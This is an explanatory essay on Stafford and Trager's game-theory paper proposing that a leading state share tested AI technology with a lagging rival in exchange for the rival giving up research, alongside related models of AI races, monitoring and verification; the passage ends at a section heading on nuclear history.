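# Stafford and Trager's "The IAEA Solution": sharing knowledge to prevent dangerous technology races

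## The bargain the paper proposes and the race it models

*The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, is a game theory working paper about how two rival states might avoid racing each other towards a dangerous technology. It proposes that the state that is ahead (the leader) share some of its technology with the state that is behind (the laggard), and that in return the laggard give up pursuing the most dangerous kind. Stafford and Trager have artificial intelligence in mind, but they think the same analysis fits other races in which reaching some milestone first brings large benefits.

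The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to pursue them and get help with their civilian programmes in return.

The leader shares technical capability that it has already built and tested. Stafford and Trager's examples range from training another country's scientists to not imposing export controls. The leader's help can include knowledge of how to regulate a technology or operate it safely, but the laggard also ends up with more powerful technology than it had before.

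In 2022 Stafford was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, and Trager was an associate professor of political science at UCLA. Their paper is best read as a draft. Its title page is dated July 2022 and carries the notice "Preliminary. Please do not cite or distribute without permission." GovAI posted it anyway, and labels it a "Journal Article" on its web page *International institutions and agreements* but names no journal. There seems to be no journal version. CERIS's profile of Trager, *International governance of emerging technologies*, has a publication list running to 2024 that gives the journal for many of Trager's other articles but none for this one.

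### Deals that nobody enforces

No court can make a great power honour a promise about its research, so Stafford and Trager look for self-enforcing deals, in which each side does better by keeping the deal than by breaking it. Game theorists would call such a deal an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own plan alone.

In an example from Asya Magazinnik's MIT lecture *Repeated Games*, the United States and the European Union repeatedly choose between free trade and protection. If both trade freely, each gets 10 a round. If only one protects its industry, it gets 12 and the other gets 1. If both protect, each gets 4. If they play only once, both protect, because protecting gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does. They can do better if the game repeats forever. Suppose each plans to trade freely until the other protects, and then to protect permanently. This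 plan is called a grim trigger.

Whether the threat is strong enough depends on how patient the players are. Game theorists multiply a payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each period a player has to wait for it. A payoff of 10 in every period forever is then worth 10/(1 − δ) today. A player who cheats gets 12 once and 4 in every later period, which is worth 12 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating if δ is at least 1/4. Stafford and Trager set δ to 0.95 in the numerical examples they plot, so their states are patient and value a permanent income of 1 per period at 20.

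The injured side must also want to carry out the threat, and it will if the punishment is itself an equilibrium, where protecting is each side's best reply once it expects the other to protect. There must also be no last round that both sides can foresee. Slantchev (2004), in the lecture notes *Game Theory*, shows how a game like this one unravels when the players know which round is last. No punishment can follow the final round, so both players cheat in it. Cheating in the round before then can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

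### What earlier race models left out

Stafford and Trager think a race for AI differs from the classic arms race. If two navies have a hundred ships each, one more ship changes little, so extra effort brings diminishing returns. In a race for a first nuclear weapon, almost having one is worth very little, and most of the benefit comes with the final breakthrough. AI research has features of both. Ordinary advances bring benefits at once, but there may also be a much larger breakthrough ahead, and nobody knows how far away it is.

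Earlier models each left out part of this picture. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016), several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so skimping on safety helps. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. The report recommends sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity between teams, but teams cannot share in the model, and they act only once, so they cannot respond to what another team did. Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic version as a possible refinement but do not develop it.

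The lack of a time dimension also affects their conclusion about information. They find that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Stafford and Trager expect information to be more helpful, because a state can hold a rival to a deal only if it has some idea of what the rival has been doing.

Fearon's (2011) model in *Arming and Arms Races* does have a time dimension. In each period, two states decide whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack, and the arms accumulate. But Fearon considers only Markov perfect equilibria, in which a state's choice depends on the current balance of arms and not on how the two sides reached it. If the arsenals are the same, a state that broke its word last year is treated the same as one that kept it. This rules out a grim trigger, and Fearon finds no role for arms control in preventing a build-up.

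Stafford and Trager treat the restriction as the important difference between Fearon's approach and their own, which may give it too much weight. Fearon conjectures in a footnote that dropping it would change nothing. He argues instead that arms control fails because a state that gets cheated may lose a war and be unable to retaliate. In Stafford and Trager's model, neither state can attack the other, though they name conflict and sabotage as possible extensions. Leaving out war probably explains some of their greater optimism about agreements.

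Repeated games like the trade example allow punishment, but every round starts from the same position, whereas states keep what they learn from one year to the next. In patent-race models, competitors cannot share what they find. Stafford and Trager say they know of no earlier model, in any discipline, that combines four features: research progress that depends on chance, with no known end date; stocks of knowledge that grow over time; players who make strategic choices throughout; and accidents that hurt everyone. Their model has all four and also lets players share part of their results.

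### The race, period by period

The two states start with different amounts of basic AI knowledge, meaning ordinary advances, which Stafford and Trager count in whole units. The leader is ahead by a knowledge gap of G units, where G is at least 1. All the units belong to one domain of AI, where each discovery builds directly on the previous one. Transformative AI (TAI), the breakthrough that ends the race and rewards whoever reaches it first, lies at some unknown level of knowledge. A government or its companies can do the research, provided that the government has better access to the companies' technology than its rival has.

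Every period runs in the same order:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. All other payoffs are in multiples of this cost.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. It also has a probability φ of causing a failure, an accident or other harm from trying out new technology. Each failure costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
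3. Both states learn whether either has reached TAI. Any discovery that goes beyond what either state knew before has a probability θ of being the one.
4. The state with more knowledge decides how many units to hand over. It can share nothing, its whole lead, or anything in between.

In the basic version both states see all of this as it happens.

Since discoveries come at random, a laggard that keeps researching always has some chance of overtaking the leader. θ never changes, so a long stretch without TAI doesn't make the next discovery more likely to produce it. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, θ is 0.1 and ν is 0.4. TAI then takes ten new discoveries on average, and a state researching alone would need 25 periods on average to make them.

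Failures are independent of discoveries, so a state can have both in one period, or a failure without a discovery. Stafford and Trager define failure broadly, borrowing three categories of risk from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe: accidents, such as a self-driving car that does not detect pedestrians; misuse, such as terrorists fitting explosives to a commercial drone; and structural effects, as when a new algorithm makes it easier to destroy a rival's nuclear forces and so gives someone a reason to strike first.

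In each period, a unit of knowledge is worth α to the leader if only the leader holds it, and α/2 to each state if both do. If the leader has 7 units and the laggard has 5, the leader gets 4.5α a period (five shared units at α/2 and two exclusive ones at α) and the laggard gets 2.5α. Now suppose the leader discovers an eighth unit. If it shares nothing, it gets 5.5α a period from then on and the laggard stays at 2.5α. If it shares one older unit, it gets 5α and the laggard gets 3α. Sharing a unit therefore reduces what the leader gets in every later period by α/2 and increases what the laggard gets by the same amount.

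Sharing moves benefits from one state to the other without changing their total. The same is true of the laggard's own research as long as it is rediscovering what the leader already knows. When the laggard stops, the two states save the cost of that research and avoid the failures it would have caused. Leaving TAI aside, their combined savings average 1 + 2φλ per period.

The first state to reach TAI also gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ in each of those periods. If both reach it in the same period, each has an even chance of winning. Once TAI is reached, neither state has any further moves, but both keep receiving the benefits of their basic knowledge forever.

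### The pact and its trigger

If neither state takes the other's past behaviour into account, the usual result is a race. In what Stafford and Trager call a Perpetual Race, both states do research until one of them reaches TAI. In a Limited Race, a state drops out permanently once it falls too far behind. For some parameter values, there is also an equilibrium in which neither state ever does research.

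Under the technology-sharing pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one unit of less advanced knowledge with the laggard, so the gap stays at G. The leader doesn't have to share anything in a period without a discovery. On average, the laggard's knowledge grows by ν units a period, as fast as if it were doing the research itself, and it gives up only its chance of reaching TAI first.

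The one exception is that the leader does not share in the period when its discovery turns out to be TAI. This is because it learns that it has won the race before it decides what to share, and by then the laggard cannot retaliate. The exception doesn't make the whole pact unravel, because neither side can tell in advance which discovery will be the last.

A grim trigger enforces the pact. If the leader makes any other discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, successful or not, the pact ends. From the next period on, both states play the Perpetual Race or the Limited Race, whichever is an equilibrium, and never share again. Whether this threat deters both states from cheating depends heavily on the size of the gap between them.

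The threat of permanent punishment simplifies the model but is less plausible between governments. Magazinnik points out that this "grim trigger" strategy is not robust to mistakes, and that both players have an obvious incentive to renegotiate after a breakdown. A leader that expected the laggard to resume negotiations within a year or two would be less deterred from cheating. Mistakes can't arise in the basic version because both states see everything, an assumption Stafford and Trager drop only in their extensions.

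A real agreement would also have to define a "unit". Stafford and Trager leave this for later work, but they suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or that the two sides could list milestones and a schedule for disclosing them.

### Three assumptions to keep in mind

Stafford and Trager assume that technology the laggard receives never causes a failure, because the leader has already put it into practice and the laggard can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. This is plausible for design flaws but much less so for misuse and structural effects, which they also count as failures. They acknowledge that harm can come from the way a state uses or regulates a technology. A system that caused no trouble in one country may well cause some in another, and giving a rival a new military capability can be destabilising even if the capability works perfectly.

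In the paper's model, TAI causes no shared disaster. It is good for the winner and bad for the loser, and the only accidents are the ordinary failures that occur during any period of research. For Armstrong and colleagues, the whole danger is that a careless team reaches TAI first and everyone suffers. Stafford and Trager can show that a pact reduces accidents on the way to TAI, but not that TAI is any safer when the leader reaches it without a rival. This is a large omission for readers who worry mainly about the final step to TAI.

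Finally, states in the model do not choose how much to spend on safety. The failure probability φ is the same for a state in a desperate race as for one with no competitor, so only less research can reduce the number of failures. Stafford and Trager remark in a footnote that a pact would also relieve the pressure to cut corners, which seems likely, but the model does not include this effect. Trager has also co-written two papers on how states choose between safety and speed or performance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), states trade the safety of a new military technology against their performance in the race.

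## Working out whether both sides would keep the bargain

A laggard that is close behind may prefer to break the pact and gamble on reaching TAI first. A leader that is far ahead has little fear of being overtaken, so it may stop sharing. The pact holds only when the gap between the two states is one at which both do better by keeping it.

Stafford and Trager find that there is always a gap large enough that the laggard would keep its side of the bargain. With a gap that large, it has almost no chance of catching up, and its research would mostly rediscover things the leader would have shared with it. In some cases, though, the leader wouldn't keep its side at any gap.

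### When distance alone prevents a race

A race may not happen if one side is far enough ahead. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and their Proposition 1 gives the exact condition for it, which depends on α, the value of a unit of basic AI knowledge. If α is at most a threshold α*, then for every sufficiently large gap there is an equilibrium in which the laggard never does research. If α is above α*, no gap is large enough to guarantee this.

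A distant laggard might stay out because it finds research not worthwhile even when the leader shares nothing, or because the leader keeps sharing to keep it out. Each possibility sets a limit on α. The formulas below are derived from the payoffs in Stafford and Trager's paper, not quoted from it.

Take a laggard so far behind that it will never catch up. A period of research costs it 1, plus λφ on average for the failures it causes. With probability ν it gains a unit that the leader already has. That unit brings in α/2 in every later period, which is worth αδ/(2(1 − δ)) today. The laggard therefore keeps researching without a deal if

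α > 2(1 + λφ)(1 − δ)/(δν).

Now take a leader that is equally far ahead of a laggard that would race forever. The laggard's knowledge grows by about ν units a period whether it receives them or discovers them. By withholding one unit, the leader keeps the laggard one unit lower than it would otherwise have been, which is worth α/2 a period to the leader. But the laggard then starts researching, and its failures cost the leader λφ a period. The leader keeps sharing if

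α ≤ 2λφ.

Accounting for TAI doesn't change the result. The laggard's failures stop when somebody reaches TAI, which makes the pact less valuable to the leader. But under the pact the leader also keeps its final discovery to itself, which makes the pact more valuable by exactly the same amount.

A large gap prevents a race if α is below either limit, so α* is the larger of the two. Stafford and Trager's Figure 1 uses δ = 0.95 and ν = 0.25. The laggard's limit is then about 0.42(1 + λφ), which equals the leader's limit of 2λφ when λφ is about 0.27. If failures do less harm than that, a distant laggard stays out of the race only if it would have dropped out without a deal. If they do more, then for values of α between the two limits, the laggard would race forever without a deal, but the leader, already almost certain to win, is willing to share to avoid accidents.

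The laggard's limit depends on research being costly. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm moves ahead of the state of safety. In the equilibrium they call pacing, the leader may pause, but the firm behind always races until it catches up, because development costs nothing and a follower adds no risk while it stays behind. If research cost nothing and caused no failures in Stafford and Trager's model, both limits would fall to zero and distance would never prevent a race.

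### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

If α is above α*, a race may still be avoidable at a moderate gap. This is the Goldilocks effect, and Proposition 2 gives four conditions that are together sufficient for it:

- The probability of a discovery, ν, is high enough.
- The value of a unit, α, is in a middle range that starts no lower than α*.
- The probability that a discovery is TAI, θ, is low enough.
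- The stakes of the race, τ + κ, are high enough.

When all four conditions hold, the pact is an equilibrium for a range of gaps. At any smaller or larger gap, both states research until one reaches TAI.

Proposition 2 has weaker support than Proposition 1. Stafford and Trager derived it partly from the results behind Proposition 1 and partly from numerical computation, and they state it without specifying how high or low is "enough". The example they plot in Figure 2 is therefore worth working through.

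In that example, δ is again 0.95, a unit is worth α = 0.9, and one state's research causes failures that reduce each side's payoff by λφ = 0.25 a period on average. The chance of a discovery is 0.4, and the chance that a new discovery is TAI is 0.1. Winning the race brings τ = 1 a period, and losing it brings a loss of κ = 4. The laggard's limit is 0.33 and the leader's is 0.50. Since α is above both, distance alone does not prevent a race. A laggard hopelessly far behind would lose 1.25 for each period of research, including the harm from its own failures, and could expect benefits worth 3.42. A leader very far ahead would gain 0.45 a period by withholding a unit and lose only 0.25 a period to the laggard's failures.

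At smaller gaps the laggard might win, but it has to catch up with the leader before any of its discoveries can be TAI, and the leader may reach TAI first. The table shows the laggard's chance of winning a Perpetual Race and how much each state gains by keeping the pact instead of breaking it. These numbers are also recalculated from the stated payoffs. The gains are present values, in multiples of the cost of one period of research. The leader's gains are for the moment just after a discovery, when it is most tempted to cheat.

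| Knowledge gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 | The laggard breaks the pact |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | The pact holds |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader breaks the pact |

The pact is possible only when the gap is 2, as Stafford and Trager also find. At still larger gaps, the laggard's gain rises towards 10.3 and the leader's falls towards −2.3, so the pact never becomes possible again.

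The result is sensitive to α. If α is 0.8, both states would keep the bargain at a gap of 2 or 3. If α is above about 1.03, no gap works, because more valuable knowledge gives both states more reason to cheat. The leader gives up more with each unit it shares, and a laggard that overtakes the leader has more to gain from knowledge that it alone holds.

The phrase "can only be avoided" depends on Stafford and Trager's assumption that states which do not follow this particular pact fall back on one of the equilibria without cooperation. When the gap in the example is 1, the leader would be better off by about 16.6 under the pact than in a race, measured at the start of a period, before it knows whether it will make a discovery. That is about four times what the laggard would lose by accepting, so the two states together would do much better with the pact. It fails because one old unit for each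 new one is too little for a laggard that close to accept. Proposition 2 shows when this exchange rate works, but it doesn't rule out a more generous deal at a small gap, provided the leader could be trusted to keep it.

### Why higher stakes can help

The most surprising of the four conditions is that the stakes must be high enough, since cooperation might seem harder for rivals when the winner gains more and the loser suffers more.

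In their Figure 3, Stafford and Trager lower κ, the loser's loss in each period after the race, from 4 to 1 and keep everything else the same. A laggard one unit behind would now gain 2.5 by keeping the pact, but the leader would lose 1.2, and more at larger gaps, so there is no gap at which both sides would keep it.

Because losing the race has become less frightening for both states, the laggard is more willing to give up its chance of winning, and the leader is less willing to share its knowledge in exchange for certainty. When the stakes rise, the leader becomes willing to share across a larger technological gap. The laggard also becomes keener to gamble on winning, but there is always a gap at which its chances are too poor to justify the gamble. If the stakes are high enough, the leader is still willing to share at that gap.

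Repeating the calculation with other values of κ shows that the workable gap tends to widen as κ rises. It is 1 if κ is 2, and 2 if κ is 4. If κ is 9, gaps of 3 and 4 both work, although the leader barely breaks even at a gap of 4. But if κ is 2.5, no gap works, since a laggard one unit behind would refuse and so would a leader two units ahead. This happens because the model counts knowledge in whole units. Stafford and Trager suspect that the same simplification may explain the cases in which a gap of 1 is enough.

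Higher stakes have the opposite effect in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything. In one case, the paper's formulas imply that with a winner's advantage of 1, two equally capable states can sustain a pause if each thinks losing control of the technology would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. With an advantage of 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.8.

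The models differ on the effect of a bigger prize because the leader's part in the bargain is different. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states have to hold back and neither can offer the other anything in return, so a bigger prize only makes racing more tempting. Under the technology-sharing pact, the leader carries on and is certain to get the prize, so a bigger prize makes it willing to offer more. Both models find that racing is most attractive when the two states are nearly level.

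### How people behave when they fall behind

These calculations assume that a laggard estimates its chances correctly and gives up when they are too low. Two recent experiments offer evidence on whether people do this.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split the prize.

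A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that affected only them and wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The data did not support either of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, which were that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that a person's general appetite for risk would matter.

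They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. In their fullest regression, if both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but the effect is not statistically significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

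Even a solid result would be weak evidence about whether laggards give up, because players cannot quit the game. Unsafe also earns more in every round, and a player too far behind to win risks nothing by choosing it, since setbacks happen only to winners. In Stafford and Trager's model, failures hurt both states. The model also assumes that no state can choose to be less careful, and the experiment is more relevant to that assumption. If a trailing state cut corners, its failure probability φ would be higher, and so would the leader's limit of 2λφ. A leader far ahead would then have more reason to keep sharing.

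Kassab and Xie (2025) ran a closer test in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, because they let players stop investing. In the laboratory, 94 people played 470 two-person races to reach 16 points of knowledge and win a prize of 20. In each round a player could invest nothing, gain one point for 0.2, or gain two points for 0.8. If both invested, each got an extra point. In the equilibrium that Kassab and Xie tested, a player who is two or more points behind gives up at once.

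Many players kept investing for longer than the theory predicted. Players two points behind invested nothing only 21% of the time and made the maximum investment 61% of the time. The share investing nothing rose to 33% at a gap of three points and 53% at four, and averaged 94% at five or more. Play also moved closer to the theory as people gained experience. Earlier evidence is less favourable to the theory. Kassab and Xie note that in a patent-race experiment published by Zizzo in 2002, investment did not change with the gap in the way that theory predicted.

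People seem to give up when they are far enough behind, but later than the theory predicts. Governments may behave differently from people playing for about 20 Canadian dollars. If they are similarly stubborn, a laggard may turn down the pact at gaps where the model predicts it would accept. That stubbornness would not make the leader more willing to share at larger gaps, because the leader already assumes that the laggard will race forever. In the worked example, if the laggard refused at a gap of 2, the pact could not hold at any gap.

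## Choosing the payment and checking for cheating

Under the technology-sharing pact, the leader strengthens its rival each time it shares technology. Paying the rival in money instead looks safer, because the leader would keep its technology and move further ahead with each discovery. Stafford and Trager see this as an advantage, since the further behind the laggard is, the less likely it is to rejoin the race because of an unexpected event. But the growing gap can stop the two states from making a deal at all.

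### How a cash deal unravels

A single large payment fails at once, because the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. The leader would have to keep paying for as long as the laggard did no research. Stafford and Trager model such payments in an extension. If a state that falls far enough behind would give up anyway (a Limited Race), the deal can unravel in four steps:

1. The leader makes discoveries and shares none of them, so the gap grows. A race now threatens the leader less, and the most it would pay to avoid one falls.
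2. At some gap the laggard would stay out even without payment, so the leader stops paying.
3. The laggard foresees this. Shortly before the gap gets that large, it does better to race while it still has a chance than to wait for the last few payments.
4. The leader foresees that the laggard will leave, so it stops paying at a smaller gap. That gives the laggard a reason to leave earlier still.

The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, back to the start, so the two states never make the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the gap stays the same and the laggard can always threaten to resume racing.

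Cash deals do not always unravel. Suppose the leader is one discovery away from the point where it would stop paying. If the chance of a discovery is 0.4 per period, it will reach that point in 2.5 periods on average. If the chance is 0.02, the average wait is 50 periods, and the laggard may be content to keep collecting payments.

Stafford and Trager's computations show that in some cases where ordinary discoveries come quickly but TAI is probably a long way off, only technology sharing works. The quick discoveries make the cash deal fail, while the distance to TAI means the laggard can expect to receive shared technology for a long time. For other parameter values, both kinds of deal work, or only cash does. In some cash deals, the leader eventually stops paying even though the laggard will then race until somebody reaches TAI, so the payments only delay the race.

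A footnote mentions a third form of payment, in which the leader lets the laggard use a system without explaining how it works, for example through an API (an online interface to a model that stays on its owner's computers). Stafford and Trager do not model this. Access would probably have the same weakness as cash, since the leader could cut it off at any time and the laggard's own knowledge would not keep pace. The exception would be a system good enough to speed up the laggard's research.

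### When the laggard can work in secret

In Stafford and Trager's Hidden Research extension, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. A laggard that cheats may reach TAI first. If its research goes badly, it still receives the leader's technology and never falls further behind than it was at the start.

Cheating is less attractive for two reasons. The laggard cannot make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, so it gets no benefit from them until it starts to race openly. Its secret research may also cause a failure, in which case the leader infers that the laggard has been cheating and ends the pact. If the chance of a failure were 5% a period, a secret programme would have a 60% chance of lasting ten periods without one.

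Stafford and Trager find numerically that the laggard gains from cheating for some parameter values but not for others. The pact can survive if TAI is many periods away, or if failures are very likely or very harmful. For some values, the laggard would stay honest even if secret research never caused a failure, because it would have to pay for that research while it gets the leader's discoveries for free.

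An accident is less certain to expose cheating in practice than in the model. The leader has to learn of the accident and trace it to forbidden research, and a small secret test may do little visible harm. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But a state has good reason not to report an accident that would reveal it had broken a pact.

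### When the leader can hide its discoveries

In the Hidden Discoveries extension, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so it cannot demand one old unit of knowledge for each new one. Instead, the leader hands over one unit every K periods. The pact ends if the leader ever fails to do so or if the laggard does any research.

The pact can now end through bad luck, even if the leader never cheats. If the leader makes too few discoveries, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this apart from cheating, so the pact ends.

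A longer interval K between payments protects the leader from bad luck but gives the laggard less. In the earlier example, the gap is 2, the leader makes a discovery with probability 0.4 each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being TAI. If both states kept their word, a payment every two periods would give the leader about a 45% chance of running out of knowledge to share before it reached TAI. That chance falls to 8% with a payment every three periods and to 1% with one every four. These figures are calculated from the stated probabilities and do not show that both states would want to keep the deal.

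Stafford and Trager's numerical analysis suggests that this kind of pact is an equilibrium if the likelihood and value of ordinary discoveries are both in a middle range and each discovery has a low enough chance of being TAI. They call the two extensions a strong test because, in each, one state has no means of monitoring the other. But neither extension covers a pact in which both states have to guess. They also concede that real agreements will often need some way to detect cheating, at least on a large scale.

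### Hidden capabilities and the temptation to race

Secrecy does more damage in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which studies two firms whose danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and safety advances at a fixed speed g below 1.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two tied firms race until they reach the level of safety and then slow down to speed g. If they are somewhat above that level, they pause and let safety catch up, but if they are too far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is behind and racing to catch up, the leader waits or keeps developing, whichever gives it the higher payoff.

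The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant risk of disaster that would make a race worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium. Two firms that start level with safety cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either could do better by racing whatever the other did.
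- If it is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader at the level of safety would gain by holding back for a while.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Two level firms would both do better by pacing, but the race continues if each firm expects the other to race. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by first waiting for the rival to catch up.

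Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress becomes public, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. Pacing still fails in the lowest region and survives in the highest, however long the lag. In between, as long as the risk never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Each firm threatens to race forever if it sees the other speed up, but if the lag is too long, the cheat will already have built a lead its rival cannot close. With the numbers above and a constant risk of disaster, their formula implies firms can tolerate a lag about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organisation METR, track progress inside the firms.

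This result matters more for the laggard's promise than for the leader's. The technology-sharing pact lets the leader keep developing TAI, and the laggard has already given up its chance of reaching TAI first, so the leader's secrecy harms the laggard less. But a laggard with a secret programme gets a similar head start and also receives the leader's technology. In Stafford and Trager's model, the cost of research and the risk of exposure discourage such a programme, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model development is free and causes no accidents that would reveal it.

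Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that better monitoring does not always help. In their model, a firm that stops developing cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But if each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a firm loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop.

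### Growing compute and the time to respond

A state that discovers cheating also needs time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how the time available shrinks as computing power grows. Under the agreement, a leader and a follower both pause research on capabilities but continue research on safety. The follower starts six months behind. About 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as it approaches a leader that has stopped, so it would need 12 months to catch up.

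Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the less time it needs to catch up, even though the visible gap has not changed. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, while the rival gets 0.6. If the rival does catch it in time, the two race and each gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%.

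As the time to respond shrinks, reaching that 32% takes more intensive monitoring. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on it, because that is all it gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
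| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The limit comes at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts at least until month 31.8, after which too little of the 36-month pause remains for cheating to succeed. If it costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin. A two-month delay in restarting development moves the limit to month 10.9. Closer rivals have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

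Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the same calibration, a leader that waited out the full pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Gan considers safety research in two further cases. In the first, the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does. This makes cooperation safer, and it lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. In the second, there is no agreement, so the leader slows down while the follower races, and both remain dangerous until each has completed its own development. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the probability of catastrophe falls from 90% to 35%.

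In Gan's model, only safety knowledge is shared, and it does not speed up the follower's development. The tested technical capability shared under the pact would, because more capable AI speeds up research. Stafford and Trager leave this out by giving both states the same fixed chance of a discovery, so a gap of two units is always equally hard to close. The leader's research would speed up too, since the leader does not pause under the pact. But if the laggard's research sped up more, the laggard would be more tempted to break the pact even if the gap stayed the same.

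### What inspectors could find

Stafford and Trager expect large-scale cheating to show up in hiring and purchases, which is plausible for big data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the verification of AI agreements into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. Satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the worldwide total to specific facilities, although it was looking only for large ones.

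The laggard promises to do no research, which is harder to check than a promise not to run a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also describes the available methods as varying in maturity.

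Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 nuclear verification tools and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates compulsory inventories of data centre hardware the least feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them, and a database of public information about AI the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. But a laggard hiding its research would take care to leave little for such a database to collect.

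## Comparing the result with nuclear history and with AI

Stafford and Trager test their argument against one historical case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. About 40 countries have since become capable of building a bomb, but only nine have one. Stafford and Trager partly credit the treaty for this.

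### How the treaty became a trade

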